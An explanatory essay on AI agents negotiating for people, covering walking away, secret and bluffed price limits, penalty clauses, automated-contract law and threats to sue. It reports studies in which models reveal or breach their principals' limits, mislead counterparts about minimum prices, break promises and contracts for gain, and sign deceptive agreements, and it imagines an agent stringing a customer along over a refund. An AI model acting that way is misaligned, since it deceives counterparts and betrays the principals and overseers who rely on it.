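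Most of the sellers in that study did worse when the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost and the right move was to leave. In those cases, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. Some buyers' agents never left and kept asking for discounts until the 30-round limit, even though the seller had stated a firm minimum.

Bergemann and colleagues tested five stronger models from 2025, each playing buyer and seller against all five, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, no price could suit both sides. The models rarely accepted a loss, although the paper introduces the experiment with a warning, based on earlier research, that leading models accept loss-making deals and fail to leave hopeless negotiations. When a deal was possible, every model accepted a loss less than 1% of the time. When no deal was possible, buyers accepted a loss at most 0.4% of the time and sellers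 between 0% and 2.3%.

Agents did worse than those averages against a tough opponent. In hopeless negotiations with OpenAI's o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. The agents' instructions also stated the limit as a hard rule and told them to calculate their gain before acting. A user who simply types "don't go below $60" may get less reliable results.

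Newer models rarely make a deal when they should leave. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each negotiate 1,800 times in a test called TERMS-Bench. A fixed program made the counterpart's decisions and a language model only put them into words, so the researchers could attribute differences in the results to the agents. In 600 of its negotiations, each model should have left without a deal. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once.

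Avoiding bad deals was fairly easy in this test, since simple scripts that conceded a fixed percentage each round never accepted one either. Respecting the limit also didn't guarantee a good price. When a deal was possible, the models' average share of the gains ranged from 19% to 69%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which closed the most deals, captured only 52%.

In most of these tests an agent that leaves gets nothing, so they measure whether it refuses a loss but not whether it recognises a better alternative. Zhang and colleagues also ran 192 commercial scenarios in which a merchant's agent could receive something for walking away. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, walked away 66% of the time and lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. Claude Opus 4.6 walked away as often as the best simple script but earned $68,592, compared with the script's $48,776.

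Recent models still sometimes try to accept deals that are worse than no trade. Claude Sonnet 5, one of ten models that Erdogan and colleagues tested in bargaining over a single good, did so in 8.9% of negotiations when it was told nothing about the other side's value, in 5.6% when it was told only whether a worthwhile deal existed, and never when it was told both values. Its prompt always included its own limit, so it had the information it needed to refuse.

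Training can make an agent better or worse at walking away. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led them to close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error recovered the lost deals but gave up some of the gains. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from foolishly accepting. A better reward may solve this problem. After training, the seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) never sold below cost, while error rates among untrained open models reached 38.3%.

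Ordinary code can also enforce a limit. Liu added a code check on one model's binding steps, which removed nearly all of its unauthorised agreements. The check has to use the current limit. In Liu's benchmark, the principal sometimes tightened the limit during the negotiation, and 13% of the agreements the models reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

The principal can also mistakenly give the agent her budget, which is what she can afford, instead of her reservation price, which depends on her alternatives. A buyer who can get the product at the listed price has no reason to pay more, however large her budget. But in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, when buyers had a budget 20% above the listed price, several models paid more than that price, often after the seller had asked for the budget and the agent had revealed it. Across all models, the average discount was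 nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest.

### Keeping the limit secret

An agent can refuse any deal worse than its principal's limit and still reveal that limit to the other side. The 17 open-weight models in Liu's benchmark revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, but agreed to something worse than the limit in 1% to 26%. In one dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent said that she would settle for $165 but would file a formal complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145, and she got $145.

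To measure how much an agent loses by stating its limit, Liu wrote a careful rule-based agent, which captured 70% of the available gains. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit and changed nothing else, it captured none. This was a worst case, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly the stated limit and stay there. Present AI counterparts often fail to exploit such information. Liu also added the sentence to the messages of two language models. In negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and where the model had not already revealed its limit itself, the models' shares of the gains fell by 30 and 32 percentage points.

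A committed floor, by contrast, should be disclosed. The bicycle seller wants the buyer to know about the $85 floor but not about the $60. An agent with both figures in its prompt could reveal the $60. Since a locked agent can't sell below $85, the seller can leave the $60 out of its instructions.

### Bluffing about a limit

The seller could also have his agent bluff about a minimum price instead of locking one in. Suppose the agent says it can't go below $85 when it would accept $65. If the buyer believes it, she pays $85 and gains $15, just as she would if the minimum were real. An objection to the bluff therefore has to rest on something other than the financial outcome.

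The two cases differ in what the buyer knows when she decides. If the floor is real, the agent has truthfully told her that she must pay $85 or go without the bicycle. If the floor is a bluff, she could also have bought the bicycle for less, and the agent lied to stop her from finding out.

Defenders of bluffing can argue that hagglers expect it. Sellers exaggerate their minimum, buyers understate their maximum, and both allow for this. A buyer who doubts the seller can refuse and see what happens. A bluff can also do less harm than a binding minimum. If a buyer will pay at most $80 for a bicycle, an agent that bluffed about a higher minimum can back down and sell it for $75, while an agent bound to that minimum loses a sale that both people wanted.

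That defence is reasonable for posturing, such as "I'd hate to let it go for $70". It is much weaker for "my instructions are locked at $85 until Monday", which is a factual claim, like saying that someone else has bid $90. The buyer may well rely on it, and if agents often make such claims falsely, buyers will stop believing the true ones. One person's bluff about a bicycle hardly affects buyers' trust. But if a company's model bargains for a million people, how often it makes false claims determines how far anyone can believe any of those people's agents. If it makes them often, honest sellers would have to pay for more proof.

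A user who asks for a good price has not authorised the agent to lie. Liu says an agent has a duty of candour, which includes making no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. Yet in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents' misconduct towards the other side rose when a user was present, even when that user sent only neutral stock messages.

Language models mislead the other side about their price limits even when nobody tells them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. Another model rated how honest the better-informed agents were about their own limits. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means misleading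 but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. Outright lies were rarer, but one Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

The misleading agents didn't profit. With all five models, the better-informed side got less than half the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers who knew the buyer's limit took only 29%. The uninformed agents opened with hopeful guesses and conceded slowly enough to finish ahead, so their ignorance worked rather like a commitment. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only prices, without messages, the uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage to the informed sellers.

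An agent loses little money by being honest when its bluffs don't work, but it could lose more against agents trained to maximise profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to do this as a seller. Its prices rose and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was higher than the goods were worth to the buyer. The messages seem to have mattered, because in one condition removing them cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 63% to 2.5%.

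An honest agent can still bargain by asking for $95, declining to reveal its limit, turning down $70, and mentioning a rival bid or a locked minimum price if there is one. If the seller wants the agent to tell the buyer that $85 is final, he can commit to that price and accept that he may have to keep the bicycle.

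## Penalty clauses and agreed sanctions

The threat to walk away is useful before a deal is made. After that, each side depends on the other to keep its word, and a penalty clause gives each side a reason to expect that the other will.

Suppose a contractor agrees to fit a café's new kitchen by Friday. If he is late, the owner loses $800 in sales. On Wednesday she could threaten to pay him $800 less unless he finishes on time, but he never agreed to that, and withholding the money might break the contract. Their agents could instead write an $800 deduction for lateness into the contract before anyone signs, so that the contractor can refuse the clause or ask for a higher price.

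He may even want to propose it himself. Suppose there is an even chance that another customer will offer him work that week, and that he would gain $500 by taking it and finishing the kitchen late. Without a penalty he will take it, so the owner expects to lose $400 on average and will pay that much less for the kitchen. With an $800 penalty he will turn the other work down, which costs him $250 on average. If he adds $325 to his price, both of them are $75 better off. (This assumes that she has no other practical way to recover her losses.)

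The State Bar of Michigan notes that a seller can win important business by offering a penalty clause for lateness, because it signals commitment. The signal is believable because the clause costs little to a seller who is rarely late and a lot to one who often is.

In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the leading English judgment on penalties, the UK Supreme Court said that a deterrent clause is no different from an inducement in that both aim to influence conduct. The payments can also be identical. A contractor gets $6,325 for finishing on time and $5,525 for finishing late, whether the contract sets a price of $6,325 with an $800 penalty for lateness or a price of $5,525 with an $800 bonus for punctuality.

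### How large the penalty should be

The table compares outcomes at three sizes of penalty with delivery on time. In the last column, the other customer's work has become more valuable, so the contractor would gain $1,200 from delay.

| Penalty | Delay would gain him $500 | Delay would gain him $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | Late: contractor +$200, owner −$500 | Late: contractor +$900, owner −$500 |
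| $800 | On time | Late: contractor +$400, owner $0 |
| $5,000 | On time | On time, unless they renegotiate |

A $300 penalty is too small to prevent the delay or to compensate the owner. If the contractor stands to gain $500 from being late, any penalty over $500 would prevent the delay. But a penalty of $800, equal to the owner's loss, also ensures that he will be late only if he gains more than she loses, which is when the delay benefits the two of them together. With a $550 penalty, he would accept other work worth $600 to him, although the delay would cost her $800.

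When he would gain $1,200 by being late, the $800 penalty lets him compensate her in full and keep $400. Economists call it an efficient breach when one party gains more by breaking a promise than the other loses. The $5,000 penalty prevents this, and they lose the $400 gain unless they renegotiate. He could offer her $1,000 to accept the delay, which would leave each of them $200 better off. But she might hold out for more, or he might run out of time to reach a deal.

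An oversized penalty also makes accidents expensive. If there is a 5% chance that a burst pipe will make him late, the $5,000 clause costs him $250 on average, compared with $40 for the $800 clause. He will want a higher price for taking that risk.

*A theory of efficient penalty* compares this argument against large penalties with the usual economic view that courts should enforce whatever rational parties expressly agree to. That view has some merit, because a new contractor with no reputation may need to stake $5,000 to win the job, and the owner may have reasons for wanting the work done by Friday that aren't reflected in her sales. But it assumes that both parties understood the clause, which is doubtful if their agents wrote it.

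### What courts will enforce

Lawyers usually call an agreed sum "liquidated damages" if courts will enforce it and a "penalty" if they won't. In the United States, the test is whether the sum is reasonable. For sales of goods, the rule is section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states adopt. New York's version, *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (New York State Senate, 2014), allows an amount that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy another way.

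Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, has a similar test without the last of these. According to Trans-Lex's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, an unreasonably large sum is unenforceable on grounds of public policy. In the kitchen example, $800 should pass, partly because lost sales are hard to prove. A New York decision available on Justia holds that a sum is valid if it is reasonable compared with either the expected harm or the actual harm. The owner could therefore still collect $800 if the café had a quiet weekend and lost only $100.

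English courts apply the Makdessi test, under which a clause fails if the burden it puts on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the promise kept. The innocent party has no proper interest in punishing the other party, but may have legitimate interests beyond compensation.

Makdessi sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the last two instalments of the price and could have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The UK Supreme Court upheld both terms, though they didn't match any measurable loss, because the buyer had paid for goodwill that depended on his loyalty. In a case decided alongside his, a driver refused to pay an £85 charge for overstaying a two-hour limit at a shopping centre by almost an hour. The court upheld the charge by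 six to one, even though an extra hour may cost a landowner nothing, because the landowner had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers.

An American court could reach the same result, but only by treating the £85 as a reasonable figure for a loss that is hard to prove. The $5,000 kitchen clause would probably fail in both countries, unless the owner had much more at stake than $800 in sales.

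When an English court rejects a penalty, the whole clause becomes unenforceable. The court doesn't substitute a fair sum, and the innocent party has to prove her loss in the ordinary way. A contractor who knows this won't fear a $5,000 penalty, because he will expect to pay only what the owner can prove, which may be less than $800. An agent that pushes for the largest possible penalty can therefore leave its principal with a weaker threat than if it had asked for a defensible sum.

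### Clauses that neither principal has read

Suppose the two agents settle the kitchen contract, including the $5,000 penalty, and neither the owner nor the contractor reads it. Under the American rules on electronic agents, the contract isn't invalid just because no human reviewed it. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for states from the United Nations trade law commission UNCITRAL, has the same rule. It also attributes an automated system's actions to the party using the system, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

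An optional article limits this. The owner could not rely on the clause if the contractor could not reasonably have expected his agent to accept it and the owner knew, or should have known, that he didn't expect it. The article would help a contractor whose agent accepted an $80,000 penalty on a $6,000 job, since anyone reading the contract would suspect a mistake. It is harder to apply to a $5,000 penalty, and harder still if nobody on the owner's side read the contract either.

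Businesses can also agree on their own rules in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, lets a party escape an agent's "unexpected outcome" and offers several definitions of that term. One covers any action that departs from the user's settings. Under this definition, if the contractor had told his agent to accept no penalty above $1,000, he could escape the $5,000 clause. But the owner can't see his settings, so she could never be sure any penalty would hold. A definition based on limits written into the contract avoids this problem because both sides can read them. Some versions also require prompt notice, and in one of these a party who stays silent remains bound.

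A court may still have to decide what the principals meant. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests that their instructions to the agents might become the evidence of their intentions, but does not claim to have solved the problem. An instruction such as "win the job" does not cover penalties. The UK Supreme Court presumes that properly advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what a penalty clause should protect. Makdessi's contract took six months to negotiate, with experienced lawyers on both sides. A court would have less reason to presume this if two agents negotiated the contract and their principals never read it.

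Some agents don't check the terms either. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents that operate a computer were given harmless-looking instructions. In 13 of the tasks, following the instruction meant entering into a deceptive agreement. Two small open models, EvoCUA-8B and EvoCUA-32B, did the harmful thing in at least one of three attempts on every one of these tasks. This is weak evidence about the strongest models, but a principal should know which kind of model is entering into agreements for him.

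The obvious remedy is to show the principal one sentence before the agent signs: "If you finish after Friday, you owe $5,000." This also helps the other side. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that customers who pass up a chance to correct a transaction have arguably adopted it as final. For small jobs, the principal could instead set a maximum penalty and let the agent accept anything below it.

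### Agents that negotiate their own contracts

Researchers studied contracts between artificial agents before language models could write them. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents that learn by trial and error use formal contracts, which transfer rewards depending on what the agents do. They proved that selfish agents who act rationally at every step will reach the best outcome for the group if they can choose from a rich enough range of contracts and observe everything in the game. Learning to use contracts raised practical problems, so they also developed a training method that led to good outcomes in several social dilemmas.

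Language models can negotiate the terms themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had two copies of a model cross a board of 16 coloured squares. Each step used up a chip of the square's colour. One player started with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so on many boards at least one of them needed the other's help. A player that reached the far corner scored 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip. Otherwise it scored nothing. The researchers prompted both players to care only about their own score.

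In the main version, players could make non-binding promises to pay for each other's later steps. The six models broke an average of 32% of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Wyse and colleagues then gave the players up to eight turns to agree on a contract before the game began. The table shows the average results over 80 boards.

| Contract | How it took effect | Both players finished | Share of best possible joint score |
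|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players chose whether to keep promises | 60% | 77% |
| Chips for named squares, as code | A program transferred each chip | 79% | 89% |
| Chips for named squares, in plain language | An AI judge reread the negotiation before each move | 57% | 75% |
| A share of finishing points, as code | A program transferred the points at the end | 62% | 78% |

The coded contract for squares immediately set a player's score to zero if it owed a chip and had none left, a harsh sanction given that a chip was worth only 5 points. But the program transferred chips automatically, so a player could hardly break the contract unless it had already spent what it owed. The improvement is therefore better evidence that automatic performance helped than that the penalty deterred breaches.

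Even an unreliable player could gain from being bound by a contract. Wyse and colleagues paired Qwen-3-30B, moving first, with GPT-4.1 on boards where each player needed the other. Without a contract, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points. With the coded contract for squares, GPT-4.1's average rose to 48.5, and Qwen's rose from 51.5 to 65.2. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, however, averaged the maximum of 70 points on these boards without a contract and 65 with one.

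The plain-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but both kinds usually left out some of the chips the players needed. Players with plain-language contracts then made fewer additional trades, often because they believed the contract was enough.

Players sometimes agreed to uneven contracts. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of the contracts for sharing points gave points to just one side. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player demanded all 20 of the weaker player's finishing points in return for its help, then settled for 18. The weaker player agreed because it would otherwise have scored nothing.

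These were mostly older or smaller models, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board once per contract type. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on 11-week catering contracts that no court or program enforced. The models were told simply to maximise their own payoff. Their counterpart was a program that kept to the contract for as long as they did.

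As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by keeping the last payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, the three models broke it in 16% to 42% of games. One Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, because forfeiting the money was cheaper. It made the same calculation as the contractor, but without a penalty like the contractor's $800, nothing made it count the customer's loss.

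Telling the models not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but it also reduced the models' payoffs. A principal who wants the other side's agent to perform reliably can't count on that agent's owner to give it such an instruction, so an agreed sanction is still useful.

### Triggers, disputes and automatic payments

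A penalty clause needs a trigger, the event that makes the money due. In one negotiation that Wyse and colleagues reproduce, a GPT-4.1 player offered a red chip for a blue square. In its next draft it offered one for the green finishing square instead, because its partner had mistakenly asked for that. The partner noticed that this draft would leave it a red chip short, and they corrected the terms before signing. Otherwise, the program would have carried out a contract that left one of them stranded.

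If the penalty applies whenever the kitchen is "not working by 5 p.m. on Friday", the contractor would owe it even if the electricity company failed to connect the supply or the owner forgot to unlock the door. If the penalty is $5,000 and lateness costs the owner $800, she would gain $4,200 by keeping the door locked. An $800 penalty would only cover her loss, so she would have no such motive. The contract should also exclude delays that she causes.

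A trigger can also be too broad. With a clause of "$800 for any breach", the contractor would owe as much for a missing drawer handle as for a kitchen without an oven. Under an older English guideline that the UK Supreme Court still considers useful for simple clauses, a single sum for breaches of very different seriousness is presumed to be a penalty, so the owner might be unable to enforce the clause at all.

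Sajja and colleagues found that agents included terms for what should happen if something went wrong only when their prompts encouraged it. Even then, the terms did little to make contracts more complete or easier to keep. About 15% of the agreements did not benefit both sides.

The contractor and owner may also disagree about the facts, such as whether the oven works. Someone has to decide, and agents may forget to say who. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examined rules that AI agents had drafted, and 27 of the 86 clauses about terminating an agent required something like "due process" or "adjudication" without naming an adjudicator. Those rules weren't commercial contracts, but the same omission in the kitchen contract would leave the oven dispute unresolved. The agents could name an inspector, or agree that a particular record settles the matter. UNCITRAL's model law allows contract terms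 to depend on a changing data source, though the data could still be wrong.

Mistakes matter more when the sanction takes effect before anyone can object. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two companies whose AI agents settle payments with each other. When they settle a payment, neither agent can read the documents containing the credit agreement and the limits on each agent's authority, so nothing checks the payment against those terms first.

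Suppose the contractor finishes the kitchen at four o'clock, but the café's internet connection fails and his message never arrives. At 5:01 a program pays the owner $800 from his deposit. Normally she would have to claim the money, but now he has to recover it from her. This matters even more for a $5,000 penalty that a court would refuse to enforce, because she already has the money. The UK Supreme Court says that a forfeited deposit can count as a penalty, so the contractor keeps his legal protection when he pays in advance, but he has to bring the case himself.

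A short delay fixes most of this. The program could freeze the $800 on Friday and pay it on Tuesday unless the contractor objects, in which case the inspector decides. The threat stays credible because he can't withdraw the money in the meantime. But his agent could object every time for free, so the contract should make the loser of the dispute pay the inspector's fee.

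## Enforcing a claim the principal already has

A penalty clause sets in advance what someone must pay for breaking a promise, but most people with a grievance don't have one. When a shop refuses a refund, a client ignores an invoice or a landlord keeps a deposit, the person out of pocket can threaten to sue, complain to a regulator or post an honest bad review. She is asking for money she believes the other side already owes her.

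### When a threat to sue is credible

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $1,000 deposit because of a stain on the carpet. She says the stain was there when she moved in, but her only proof is a blurred photograph, so she has a 40% chance of winning in court. Her threat to sue is credible without any commitment if suing would leave her better off on average:

chance of winning × award > cost of suing

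If a tenant would win $400 on average by suing her landlord, but suing would cost her $600 in fees and lost time, she would lose $200 on average. A landlord who can work this out will ignore her threat to sue. If an AI agent prepares the case and brings the cost down to $50, she would gain $350 on average. The landlord now has to take the threat seriously, even though her evidence is no better than before.

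The landlord still doesn't have to return the whole deposit. The outside option principle, which limited what a rival bid was worth to the bicycle seller, applies here too. An offer slightly above $350 should satisfy the tenant, because she can't expect more from going to court. If defending the case would cost the landlord $600, he would rather pay anything up to $1,000 than go to court, but she can't get that much unless he believes she would refuse a smaller offer.

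The $50 figure may be optimistic. An agent can draft a claim for almost nothing, but the tenant still has to pay the court's fee and perhaps spend a morning at a hearing. Even if she wins, she may struggle to collect.

A complaint or review takes only a few minutes to write, so the effort rarely makes the threat unbelievable. A complaint can also produce the refund by itself. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies for a response (*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, 2025). A review gains the tenant nothing once she has posted it, but many people will spend five minutes warning others.

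### Threatening a lawsuit that would lose money

A threat to sue can be credible even if the whole case would cost more than it brings in. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, pointed out that litigants pay their costs over time. Money a plaintiff has already spent no longer matters when she decides whether to continue.

In Bebchuk's example, the plaintiff expects to win $100 on average, and each side would spend $140. If they had to spend it all at once, she would lose $40, so the defendant could ignore her. Now suppose they spend $70 each, have a chance to settle, and then spend another $70 each. The argument works backwards from the end:

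1. Once the plaintiff has spent the first $70, continuing costs her $70 and wins her $100. She would continue, and gain $30.
2. The defendant would then expect to lose $100 in court and spend $70 getting there, so he would pay up to $170 to settle. If each side is equally likely to get to make a final offer, the settlement is $30 half the time and $170 the other half, or $100 on average.
3. Spending $70 to reach a $100 settlement is worthwhile, so the threat to sue is credible from the start. The defendant does better to settle before she files.

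Bebchuk concluded that plaintiffs have credible threats in many more cases than economists had thought, including many with small stakes. A follow-up paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), adds that dividing the costs more finely may help the plaintiff and can never hurt her.

Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, reject the second step. They argue that nobody in real settlement talks can make a final offer, because a plaintiff who names a figure has to wait for an answer, and the defendant can counter with $30. Since $30 is all she would gain by continuing, she has no reason to go to court, and the defendant has no reason to offer more. She can foresee this and won't spend $70 to get $30, so Bebchuk's threat fails from the start.

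Their reply depends on the plaintiff being unable to commit herself to a trial, but a locked AI agent could make that commitment for her. If the agent had to pursue the case to judgment unless the defendant met its demand, it could ask for almost $240, which is the $100 he expects to lose plus his $140 in costs. A binding threat to sue can thus extract far more than the $100 the claim is worth, because the other side fears the legal bills. An agent that demands no more than its principal honestly claims would avoid the worst of this excess.

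Staged costs also help defendants. Schwartz and Wickelgren imagine a claim worth $200 and a defence that would halve its value but cost each side $140. No defendant would spend $140 to save $100. But if the cost came in two stages of $70, he would pay for the second, because by then $70 would save him $100. The plaintiff would net only $30 from that stage after paying her own $70, so he could settle for $30. She wouldn't spend $70 on the first stage to get $30, so she would drop a claim worth $200. If an AI agent cut her costs to $5 a stage, she would net $90 by the same reasoning. Cheap legal work therefore also protects people with good claims from opponents who try to make those claims too expensive to pursue.

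A plaintiff may also have reason to start a case that looks like a loser because she can drop it later. Grundfest and Huang (2006), in *The Unexpected Value of Litigation*, compare a lawsuit to a research project that a company can abandon when the results are bad. Suppose a tenant's claim is worth $100 on average, and the two stages of her lawsuit would cost $20 and $90. If she had to complete both stages, she would lose $10 on average. But in the first stage she sees the landlord's inspection report, which is equally likely to make the claim worth $200 or nothing. If she continues only when the report helps her, she expects to gain $35. An agent committed to suing would have to continue either way, so the commitment would cost her $45 on average unless it frightened the landlord into settling.

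### What a representative may threaten

The U.S. Code's *False or misleading representations* forbids debt collectors to threaten any action that they can't legally take or don't intend to take. Suppose a collector's agent writes to 10,000 people who owe $80 each and warns them of a lawsuit, although the collector never sues over less than $500. Every letter breaks the rule, even if every debt is real. To comply, the agent would need to know which debts its principal intends to sue over. A commitment helps because a standing instruction to file on the first of the month is good evidence of that intention.

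The same section forbids collectors from misstating a debt or falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. A language model could do either by accident. The statute mainly covers people who collect consumers' debts for someone else, so it wouldn't usually apply to the tenant's agent or to a shop collecting debts from its own customers. It would still be a sensible standard for agents in both cases, because a false threat misleads a landlord just as it misleads a debtor.

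Threats of prosecution have their own rules. The American Bar Association once told lawyers not to threaten criminal charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil case, but later dropped the ban from its model rules. Its Formal Opinion 92-363, from 1992, allows such a threat on three conditions, which the North Carolina State Bar's *When May a Lawyer Threaten the Other Party with Criminal Prosecution* explains:

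- The alleged crime is related to the civil claim.
- The lawyer has good grounds for both the claim and the charges.
- The lawyer doesn't suggest any improper influence over the prosecution.

A lawyer who does not intend to bring charges may not threaten them. Under this approach, a shopkeeper's lawyer could mention prosecution to a customer whose cheque bounced. But a client who lost $50,000 to a fraudster couldn't demand $75,000 for keeping quiet, and a wife couldn't threaten to report her husband's tax evasion to get a better divorce settlement.

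States differ on threats of prosecution. New York still bans threats of criminal charges made solely for advantage in a civil matter, though the New York City Bar reads the ban as not covering non-criminal proceedings, such as a complaint to a regulator. In Illinois, according to the state bar association, a lawyer's demand letter may describe the criminal statute accurately but may not say that paying will avoid prosecution. An AI agent that raised prosecution would have to know which state's rules apply, judge whether the evidence supports a criminal charge, and ignore unrelated secrets it finds in its user's email. Few users need an agent to do all that to collect on a bounced cheque, so a designer could reasonably have it leave prosecution out of its letters unless a lawyer approves.

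In the extortion case *United States v. Jackson*, a federal appeals court held in 1999 that a threat to someone's reputation is wrongful if the speaker has no plausible right to the money demanded, or if the threat has no connection with that right. The defendant, a 22-year-old woman, had demanded $40 million from the entertainer Bill Cosby and threatened to sell a tabloid her story that he was her father. The court ordered a new trial because the jury hadn't heard this test, but on rehearing it upheld the conviction because she had no rightful claim to the money, according to Open Casebook.

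The judges gave examples of threats they doubted Congress meant to punish. The buyer of a defective product might threaten to sue, complain to a consumer agency or contact a television programme unless the manufacturer honours its warranty. A club might threaten to post a list of members who haven't paid their dues. Carrying out these threats may itself get the money paid, which ends the dispute. A blackmailer, by contrast, normally gets nothing by publishing the secret and can demand more money after being paid.

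Threatening to post an honest review passes this test if the review concerns the purchase in dispute. A diner's agent may say that she will describe the cold soup online unless the restaurant refunds the $12 she paid for it. It may not demand $200, or offer to keep quiet about the chef's affair. A real claim doesn't excuse every method of enforcing it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hobbs Act*, a guide for prosecutors, notes that courts have rejected such a claim as a defence when the defendant used violence.

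The claim also has to belong to the person who gets the money. *Avenatti Pet. App* (2024) reproduces a court's account of how the lawyer Michael Avenatti, while representing a youth basketball coach against Nike, threatened to damage the company's reputation unless it paid him millions. He made his client's settlement depend on that payment without telling the client, and was convicted of extortion and fraud. A company that runs AI agents could create a milder version of this conflict by having them demand a "case fee" for the company before settling a user's refund.

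Another risk under English law is that a court may later undo the settlement. The UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) concerned a travel agent that sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan, on flights that only one airline operated. During a dispute over unpaid commission, the airline cut the agent's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60 and gave notice to end their contract. It was entitled to do both. To stay in business, Times Travel signed a new contract that gave up its claims, then sued to have that contract set aside.

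It lost. The judges agreed that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but the pressure has to be illegitimate, and in commercial bargaining it rarely is. English courts had found such duress in two situations. In one, someone uses knowledge of a crime by the other party, or by that party's close relative, to obtain a personal benefit. In a 1904 case, a wife had promised to repay money that her husband had misappropriated, to keep the victim from prosecuting him. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce her promise, even though the victim had asked for no more than he had lost.

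In the other situation, someone who already faces a claim manoeuvres the claimant into giving it up. The UK Supreme Court discusses shipowners who broke a contract to carry scrap metal, then promised the customer a substitute ship and full compensation. Once it was too late for the customer to find another ship, the shipowners offered a substitute only if the customer waived its claims. An AI agent could do the same to a customer by assuring her for weeks that her refund is coming, then offering half of it the day before her deadline to sue.

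Unlike his colleagues, Lord Burrows would also find duress when one side deliberately makes the other more vulnerable and then demands something it doesn't believe it is owed. The airline would have won even under his test, because it believed it owed no commission. It is unclear whose belief would count if an AI agent made the demand. A principal would be in a stronger position if the agent kept a record of the evidence it relied on.

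A human representative who exceeds these limits can go to prison for extortion, and a lawyer can also lose her licence. Software faces no criminal penalties, as Riedl and Desai observe, so the agent's designer has to build in the restraint that humans get from fear of punishment.

### Cheap threats and weak claims

Lower costs help people with bad claims as well as people with good ones. The table shows what a claimant can expect from suing for $1,000 when defending the case would cost the other side $600. In the first two columns of results, each side pays its own costs.

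| Chance of winning | Suing costs $600 | Suing costs $50 | Suing costs $50, and the loser pays both sides' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$300 | +$850 | +$835 |
| 40% | −$200 | +$350 | +$10 |
| 10% | −$500 | +$50 | −$485 |

At $600, only the strongest claim is worth bringing. At $50 all three are, including one that would fail nine times out of ten.

More people are suing without lawyers. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. The average number of cases they filed per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by lawyers fell slightly. *Pro Se Automation*, by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, found almost the same increase across 4.6 million cases.

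The wording of the documents suggests that AI contributed to this, although the timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Shah and Levy ran 1,600 court documents through a commercial AI detector, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the state-court complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection.

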